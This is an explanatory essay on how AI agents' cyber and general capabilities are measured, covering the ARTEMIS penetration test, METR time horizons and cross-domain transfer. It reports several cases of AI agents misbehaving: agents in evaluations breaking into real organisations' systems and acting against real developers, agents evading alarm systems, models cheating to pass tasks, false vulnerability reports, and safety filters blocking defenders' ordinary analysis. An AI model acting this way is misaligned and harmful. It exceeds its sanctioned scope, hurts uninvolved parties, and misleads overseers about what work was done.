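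The professionals received $2,000 each and could actively work for up to 10 hours over four days. The researchers had built an agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents and a separate component checks their findings before submission. They ran one version of ARTEMIS on GPT-5 and another on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time.

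Each flaw's score combined how hard it was to find and exploit with how severe it was. The severity part was 8 points for a critical flaw and 2 for a low-severity one. This table shows all the agents that found anything, along with three of the ten professionals for comparison.

| Tester | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
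| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but its exact rank depends on the scoring. The formula doesn't deduct points for false reports, and deducting three for each of ARTEMIS's two would have put it third. It also ranked third by number of valid findings and second by seriousness alone. On any of these measures, it performed like a strong professional over a ten-hour test.

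Seven of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS were false (32%), compared with two of the 71 from the professionals (3%). In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the website had sent it back to the login page, as a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

ARTEMIS also missed an important finding because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the page, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. Working through text commands helped it on an old server that modern browsers refused to open. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a promising server and never went back to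 it.

Lin and colleagues then asked why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that people found. They gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of these flaws, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found all four at least once, but seldom when the hints were very general. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out an attack. Most puzzle benchmarks show the agent where to look, because they point it at a system certain to contain a flaw.

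The study also includes a small direct test of whether puzzle scores predict success on a live network. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, the harness made for Cybench. On the university's network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, and Codex after less than 20 minutes. The ability to keep working on a large, messy problem made a large difference on the network but little on the puzzles. Two other systems refused the task and a third got stuck at the start, so all three found nothing. Each combination was run only once, so the exact gaps could easily change in a repeat.

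The university's network was realistic in ways that a range isn't. Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none of them found more than 13, and nobody knows how many remained. Its defences were less realistic, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A typical professional test also lasts one to two weeks, and that length could favour people who build on an early foothold, as the best professionals did here.

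A second authorised test provides some evidence on detection. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an attack on a separate copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same defences but no real users or data. An agent with an ordinary researcher's access found a way to reach other people's data by chaining five steps, for under £150 in model costs. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it. The test covered only one organisation's platform, but it shows that an agent can succeed in a defended environment and that alarm systems can miss some or all of its activity.

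### False alarms and the cost of checking them

AISI also asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code. This method took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". Many of the problems reported were less serious than their labels indicated, or impossible to exploit. Some were AISI's deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the real problems from the rest, so this method used the most staff time.

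False reports become a bigger problem when flaws are rare. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 pieces of code, ten of which have a serious flaw. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly reports 5% of the sound pieces. The staff receive about 59 reports, of which only nine (15%) are real. Cutting the false-report rate to 1% raises the share that are real to almost half. This rate largely determines how useful the agent is to the staff, but a benchmark in which every task contains a flaw can't measure it.

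Software maintainers have to check false reports, and so do bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. A record of valid and invalid reports from either would therefore be better evidence than a count of confirmed flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* describes weekly events at which staff used advanced models to search the public code of nine government departments, and found and fixed hundreds of flaws. Fixing them made the departments safer, but the total doesn't show how many false reports the staff had to discard, or whether ordinary scanning tools would have found the same flaws.

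For a company that wants to use an agent like ARTEMIS, the share of its reports that are valid matters as much as the number of vulnerabilities it finds. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional tester. But nearly half of its reports were false, and someone paid the professional rate would have to check all of them.

### When agents under test entered real systems

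The strongest evidence that tested security skill carries over to real networks comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems. According to Siddik's summary of Anthropic's account, the models were working on another company's capture-the-flag exercises and had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet.

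Anthropic's incidents were an accidental test of near transfer, which is whether a skill carries over to a similar task. The agents began with a practice exercise, reached real systems and still got in. Nobody had built those systems to be solvable or arranged for the staff to let the agents through, so the incidents are evidence against the claim that agents can only solve artificial puzzles.

A third case, at AISI, provides less evidence about skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation in late July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 attempts, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. An action did not have to succeed to be counted, so the count measures how often the agents acted outside the exercise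 and can't serve as a success rate against real targets.

The break-ins also don't give a success rate, because the public accounts describe the organisations that the agents entered without reliably counting the ones that kept them out. Siddik treats the developers' accounts as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the incidents. The conditions also favoured the agents in some respects. OpenAI had switched off the filters that limit its public models, and few criminals could run hundreds of agents at once. The incidents show that agents can break into some real systems without a person directing each step, but the manager can't use them to estimate how likely an agent would be to break into the company's network.

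None of this establishes far transfer, because attacking a network, like coding, gives an agent quick feedback that much other work lacks. The incidents also don't show competence in all of a professional tester's job, which includes staying within the agreed targets. A human tester who broke into an unrelated company would have failed at the job, however skilful the attack. The agents on the university's network all stayed within their targets while a researcher watched each of them.

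### Defence

A defender may have to find a flaw before an attacker does, notice an intrusion, work out what happened and repair the damage. AISI's test of its own platform shows that skill at attacking helps with the first task. Far fewer tests cover the other three tasks. RAND points out that evaluations limited to attack can overstate the overall risk because they leave out any help AI gives defenders.

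Kassianik and colleagues compared the same models on Cybench and on BOTS v1, the benchmark in which an agent uses a company's logs to investigate past attacks. GPT-5.5 led on Cybench with 94.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%. On BOTS v1, Opus 4.8 led with 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.5 got 81.0%. The two benchmarks still rank models in a similar order overall. The rank correlation works out at about 0.75 for the 13 models that had a budget of $2.10 per Cybench task and weren't mostly blocked by refusals, using the later GPT-5.6 runs. Attack scores are therefore some guide to investigation scores, but they can mislead someone choosing between the top models.

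Extra money also had different effects on Cybench and BOTS v1. On Cybench, a longer attempt gives an agent more chances to recover from a false start. In BOTS v1 investigations, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to only 73.9%. The extra money often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the important record.

The BOTS v1 scores may substantially overstate the models' skill at investigating, because the questions and answers have been public for years. Kassianik and colleagues gave six models only the questions, with no logs or tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, which suggests that they remembered many of the answers. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6% without the logs and 88.4% with them, so its full score is better evidence of investigative skill than theirs. Subtracting one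 score from the other wouldn't correct for memory in any model, since a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to find it. The full test was also easier than a fresh investigation, because 23 of the 31 questions came with answers to earlier ones.

SecurityBrief reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Simbian, leading models fell well short of working as defenders on their own. The benchmark uses real system records and changes the details to prevent memorisation. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject, so an independent repeat would be useful.

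The experiments with AI defenders show that a good result on one part of defence can hide a failure on another. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a small model, alias2-mini, in the simulated company. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model and removed malicious software that the larger model had left in place. But it never replaced the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. On MHBench, where repairing machines early was enough to protect the flags, alias2-mini defended them as well as the larger model, although it captured no flags there as an attacker.

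Safety filters may also stop a defender from using a capable model. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the filters on commercial models blocked its staff from analysing material the attackers had left behind. According to Siddik, the filters couldn't distinguish people responding to an attack from people planning one.

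## Reading a time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks are, so the manager can't tell from GPT-5.5's very different scores on Cybench and ExploitGym how large a job the model can handle. AISI's estimate that its first cyber range would take a human expert about 20 hours is more helpful. METR, which also ran the study with software maintainers, applies the same idea to a large set of tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

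### From human working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, security and general reasoning. The other seven are research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each. A program scores every task, and where a task gives partial marks, the researchers set a threshold for success.

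Then they timed professionals on the tasks. These people had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it.

An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds on each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve for each agent. This is an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. It is close to 100% for very short tasks and close to zero for very long ones:

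P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log2(h/t)))

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by e^b, whether the length goes from one hour to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

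The values of h and b are the ones that best fit the agent's passes and failures. Ge and colleagues fitted a similar curve but worked out each task's difficulty from the agents' results, whereas METR uses the time a human takes to complete it.

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR chose. To estimate the uncertainty this creates, Kwa and colleagues redraw the tasks and attempts at random many times and refit the curve each time. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

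### The curve for Claude Mythos Preview

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Take 16 hours as the value, and 3 hours and 6 minutes (3.1 hours) as the model's 80% horizon, although Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours. At 80%, the model succeeds four times for every failure, so:

b = ln(4) / log2(16 / 3.1) = 1.386 / 2.37 ≈ 0.59

Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by e^0.59, or about 1.8. The table applies the curve to six of METR's tasks. The first five are examples from Kwa and colleagues. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes the last one, which is the closest to the manager's billing system.

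| Task | Human time | Success predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 99.7% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 98% |
| Write a script that converts data to another format | 56 minutes | 92% |
| Speed up a tool for testing trades by writing code for a graphics chip | 8 hours | 64% |
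| Write payment-processing code that avoids duplicate transactions | 23 hours 37 minutes | 42% |

These are predictions for typical tasks of each length, not the model's results on these particular tasks.

A company that won't check the agent's work needs a success rate much higher than 80%. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. Reaching those odds takes about 7.8 halvings of the 16-hour horizon (ln(99) / 0.59), which leaves a task of about 4 minutes.

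That figure comes from extrapolating the curve's tail, and small changes elsewhere on the curve change it a lot. If the 80% horizon were Naam's 4 hours, the 99% point would be about 10 minutes. If the 50% horizon were really 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the 99% point would drop to about 50 seconds. A model that did better on long tasks would then look worse on short ones, only because of the curve's shape.

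Faulty tasks also make 99% reliability hard to measure. If the grader wrongly rejects good work on 2% of short tasks, no model can score 99% on them. It would also take about 300 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that an agent's true success rate was at least 99%.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a related complaint about the excitement over Mythos Preview's result, calling a 50% success rate a low bar and pointing out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that a 50% horizon can't show whether an agent is dependable enough to work unsupervised. But METR's human testers also failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time on them isn't necessarily far behind the testers.

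An agent with a 50% success rate may also do some tasks reliably and fail others every time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, describes Claude Opus 4.6's results on 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people over eight hours. The model solved four reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. Marcus and Ernest Davis had objected in 2025 to using human time as the measure of difficulty, and these results partly support them, because tasks that were all long for people varied greatly in difficulty for the model. Such differences also flatten the fitted curve, so a low value of b doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is erratic on any one task. The manager could run a trial on the billing system to find out which jobs the agent does reliably.

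### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can keep working for 16 hours or that it needs 16 hours to finish a task. An agent can also run for a long time without accomplishing much.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and nearly all can be done by typing commands. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is no evidence that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, an example Marcus gives.

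The human times come from people who knew the field but had not worked on the particular code. Someone who maintains a program remembers past bugs, knows where to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on a small set of METR's own pull requests.

If the same ratio applied to the billing system, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take someone on the billing team between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might therefore fail half the time on jobs that the team finishes in a morning. If the company would otherwise hire an outside contractor, METR's hours are a better guide to the work the agent could replace.

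### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has to decide how to score a run in which the model passed by cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. Stricter rules give shorter horizons because they don't count passes obtained by cheating. METR cautioned that these figures weren't robust.

The highest horizon is about 24 times the lowest, but the success rates behind them may differ much less. If all three curves had the same slope as the one for Mythos Preview (b = 0.59), the three horizons would correspond to success rates of 50%, 83% and at least 94% on an 11.3-hour task. When the curve is this shallow, a moderate change in the number of passes on long tasks can move the estimated horizon from hours to weeks.

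The manager should use the strictest rule, since a fix that passes the tests without fixing the bug would leave customers with wrong invoices. The choice is harder for someone measuring the limits of the model's ability. A cheated run doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do. Leaving cheated runs out avoids that error, but if the model cheats most often on the hardest tasks, the remaining runs are easier than the full set and the horizon comes out too long.

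### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models would fail. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals, but they remained wide for the newest models.

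METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent solves and some that it doesn't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein, who works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee cautions that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

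*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next major update, published on 20 November. It concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI R&D, which is research and development on AI itself. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

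The reported doubling time for the horizon is 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. Kwa and colleagues, who drew the original chart, found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth in a year, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Newsroom America instead gives four months for that chart, which would mean eightfold growth.

Longer tasks help METR test stronger models, but timing people on them takes many hours. If three people each spent a working month (167 hours) on one task, they would use 501 hours, about a fifth of all the human testing time in the original study. So METR has to rely more on estimates for the longest tasks, which determine the newest models' horizons.

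A consistent error in the human times would not affect the doubling time. If two models released a year apart had true horizons of 2 and 16 hours, the horizon would have doubled three times in 12 months, or once every four months. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, the horizons would be measured as 4 and 32 hours, which is still three doublings. If it overestimated only the long tasks, they would be measured as 2 and 32 hours. That would be four doublings, or one every three months, so progress would seem faster than it was.

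METR's update includes a section of robustness checks, and an outside analysis of the human times followed nine days later. METR usually takes the average time of the people who succeeded at each task and treats it as exact. The outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allows for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had to estimate because no tester succeeded.

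The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Their confidence intervals widened by 14% when the analysis included the uncertainty in the human times.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The people who succeed on a task tend to be the faster ones, so their average makes it look shorter than it would be for a typical tester.
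- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one tester and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Mythos Preview, that would turn 16 hours into about 7 or 37.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that might affect the doubling time. If stronger testers took on the harder tasks, the long tasks would seem shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's trend. The analysis is a forum post, and an AI system wrote almost all of its code, but the code is public, so others can check it. For now, the analysis is a reason to trust the trend more than any model's exact horizon.

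Even a reliable trend can produce very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, reaching 167 hours would take about 12 months at the new doubling time and about 24 months at the original one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticises people who took the 2025 forecast to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years. The forecast was about tasks like METR's, at a 50% success rate.

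### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are hard to reconcile. METR's bar may be lower than practical usefulness, or the findings may refer to different sets of designs. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but have not yet produced one that METR's staff would want.

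Reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving a reward for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A time horizon based only on automatically scored tasks could therefore rise quickly while a model's judgement improved more slowly.

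METR's results are consistent with that concern but don't show how large the difference is. A grade of "borderline above the bar" has no equivalent in hours, so it can't go on the same chart as a time horizon. Human graders also disagree, as METR's software maintainers did with some of their own projects' past decisions. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

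### The dispute over realistic tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, largely because its tasks are so unlike real ones. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake severely. An agent working on the billing system might face all of these difficulties.

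Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to one another and involve other people. The goal may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues at METR acknowledged these limits and ran three checks to see how much they mattered. First, they scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set, with no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

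The second check repeated the method on SWE-bench Verified, using the screeners' estimates of how long each task would take. Horizons again grew exponentially, with a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low for easy tasks, because they were meant to reflect how long someone who already knew the code would take.

For the third, they ran agents on METR's own pull requests, which contractors and maintainers had completed at such different speeds. The agents' results were compatible with their measured horizons when task length was measured by the contractors' time, but the horizons were too long when it was measured by the maintainers' time.

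These checks answer part of Witkin's criticism. They are evidence against the idea that progress happens only on the tidiest tasks, and they show that METR's hours can describe at least some real software work. They are weaker evidence about work in general. Even the messier half of METR's set consists of tasks that a program can score, so it leaves out tasks whose success is a matter of opinion. SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation, and OpenAI later found faulty tests and contamination in it. The sample of pull requests was small and came from one organisation. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out much slower progress on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

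Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased group of human testers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may well have been faster than typical programmers. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that such bias could change the horizons considerably but would have little effect on the doubling time, unless the bias was stronger for long tasks than for short ones.

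Unrealistic tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or adapted a huge game to run on a different system. Each project would take a person working alone weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' time horizons would have suggested. These projects had unusually precise specifications, and the agents could test their work as they went.

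Records from inside AI companies, by contrast, suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates 46% success on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, and Naam calculates from such records that real-world horizons are far shorter than METR's. A 16-hour horizon may therefore be too low for a new program with a complete specification and too high for a vague complaint about an old billing system.

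## Testing whether skill in code carries over to other work

Suppose the agent does well on the billing system, and the manager wants the same model to check supplier contracts and draft next year's budget. To trust it with that work because of its coding score, the manager has to assume the fourth premise, far transfer.

### The case for a general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this pattern to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. It looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores in this formula:

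score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If one value of C per model reproduces most of the scores, a model's coding results are enough to make a fair guess at its other scores. Ge and colleagues used a similar method to predict results on a benchmark they had left out of the calculation, although all four of their benchmarks involved code.

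Some tests in other fields show the same pattern. In 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced separate indices for finance, law, healthcare, strategy, engineering and economics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, one model led all six.

Code is also a tool for other work. For example, a program can build a budget spreadsheet. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents often work this way in *Agents' Last Exam*, a UC Berkeley-led benchmark of professional projects. About a third of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, but the agents mostly wrote commands and scripts instead.

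Finally, models have improved at other work in the same years that companies trained them heavily on code and mathematics. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks, rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the companies changed many other things about their models that year.

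### A perfect correlation with a low score

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% |
| B | 50% | 4% |
| C | 60% | 6% |
| D | 70% | 8% |
| E | 80% | 10% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all of the differences between the models. Model E is the best at both kinds of work, yet it fails nine out of ten legal tasks. The scores lie on a straight line (law = 0.2 × coding − 6), so even a model that scored 100% in coding would score only 14% in law. Adding 50 points to every law score would leave the correlation unchanged, because a correlation depends on how the models differ from each other and not on how well they do overall.

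The problem is worst in the hardest fields. If every model scores zero in a field, there are no differences to correlate, so that field can't affect how models rank on a general index.

Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results from November 2026 for the updated Berkeley benchmark, and four of the models tested also have scores on FrontierCode 2.0. Both benchmarks rank these four in the same order (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3), and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.95. But Astra leads Argon by 16.5 points on FrontierCode and by 2.4 on the Berkeley benchmark's professional projects. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship.

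Models can also rank in a different order on other work than on coding. On Snorkel AI's finance test, the top three models are Grok 4.6, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7, none of which is in the top three on its coding test. GLM 5.3 comes second in both finance and insurance underwriting, but 14th of 15 on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI shows only the leaders on its tests, so some of the strongest coding models may not have been tested on finance.

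A correlation also doesn't show that skill in code causes skill elsewhere. A company with more computing power may train its models better on both code and contracts. The manager can predict a model's contract score from its code score without knowing the cause, but must first know how the two scores are related, which requires testing models on contracts.

### Scales without equal units

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30, but a ten-point gain on a benchmark may reflect a small or an enormous improvement in ability, depending on what the next tasks require.

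Epoch's index has the same problem, because its units depend on the assumed curve. In the formula above, with a = 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% put a model at about −1, 0 and 2 relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. A differently shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well but change the relative sizes of these steps.

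The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so a model that is especially good at those can rise on the index partly because the mix of tests has moved towards its strengths. Lewis suggests this may explain some of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024, but considers the evidence far from conclusive.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are equal units of time, but Lewis doubts that they represent equal amounts of ability. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If minutes measured ability directly, the 426-minute gain between those two releases would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

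So a point in coding doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points in law. Lewis accepts that scores can still put models in roughly the right order, and he recommends asking specific questions in their own terms. His objection doesn't affect simple counts, which don't depend on a scale of ability. For example, the best agent on Agents' Last Exam v1.1 completed 56 of 122 projects.

### Why training favours work that a machine can check

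There is a practical reason to expect models to improve faster at code than at law. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a grader compares several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the better ones. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. With eight attempts, pass-or-fail grading and a chance of success p, the probability of getting at least one pass and one failure is:

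1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 83% if the model succeeds one time in five, but only 8% if it succeeds one time in a hundred. Training therefore helps most in fields where the model already has some success, which can widen an early lead.

The time needed for grading adds to the imbalance. Eight attempts at each of 363 tasks produce 2,904 results. Software tests can grade these without human help. If a lawyer needed an hour for each result, grading them all would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

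*Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report on training an agent for long tasks, says the supply of good tasks is a tighter constraint than the model. A useful task has to run in a real environment, have an outcome that can be checked objectively, and resemble how professionals work. The developers made a few dozen tasks by hand, then used some AI agents to build more and others to verify them.

Sun and colleagues think this imbalance helps explain their results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar profiles across fields. Both averaged about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. The researchers suggest that fields close to coding get far more coverage in training. That is plausible, but agriculture isn't obviously close to coding, and version 1.1 has only two tasks in education and information, and two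 in law.

Automatic grading can also reward the wrong thing. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but is poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's opinion rather than a measurement, though METR's tasks that need judgement raised a similar concern.

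### An experiment with office tasks

The best way to find out whether training carries over is to train a model in one field and test it in another. In most published work, researchers train a model in a single field, usually code or mathematics, and report gains only in that field. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on office work and then tested it on code, which is the opposite direction from the one that matters to the manager.

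The team at Surge AI started with an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. None was a software engineering task. The team first trained the model to imitate 3,000 good attempts by a second model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained it on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, giving partial credit for each requirement it met.

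| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-back tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (work with many software tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |

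The gain on SWE-bench Pro was about a third of the gain on the held-back office tasks. That was roughly 42 more tasks solved out of 731, which is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of tasks. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was only about three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

Mehta and colleagues then compared the model's behavior before and after training. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of runs in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. They saw similar changes in office work. In one task, the model had to calculate the share of clicks that led to a view of a store. Before training, it divided clicks by store views and accepted rates above 100%. After training, it worked out the order of events and correctly divided store views by clicks.

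This is evidence that working habits can carry over from one field to another, but it comes from a single training run. The reward gave the model some credit for making an effort on tasks it mostly failed, so part of the gain may come from giving up less often. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of imitating Kimi K2.6, whose habits may have come from its own training in code.

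Some transfer from code to other work is plausible, because checking a result and keeping the original goal in mind would help with a contract as much as with a bug. But careful checking can't replace knowledge of the field, such as which clauses a court would refuse to enforce. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on Agents' Last Exam and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field rather than an inability to carry out the steps.

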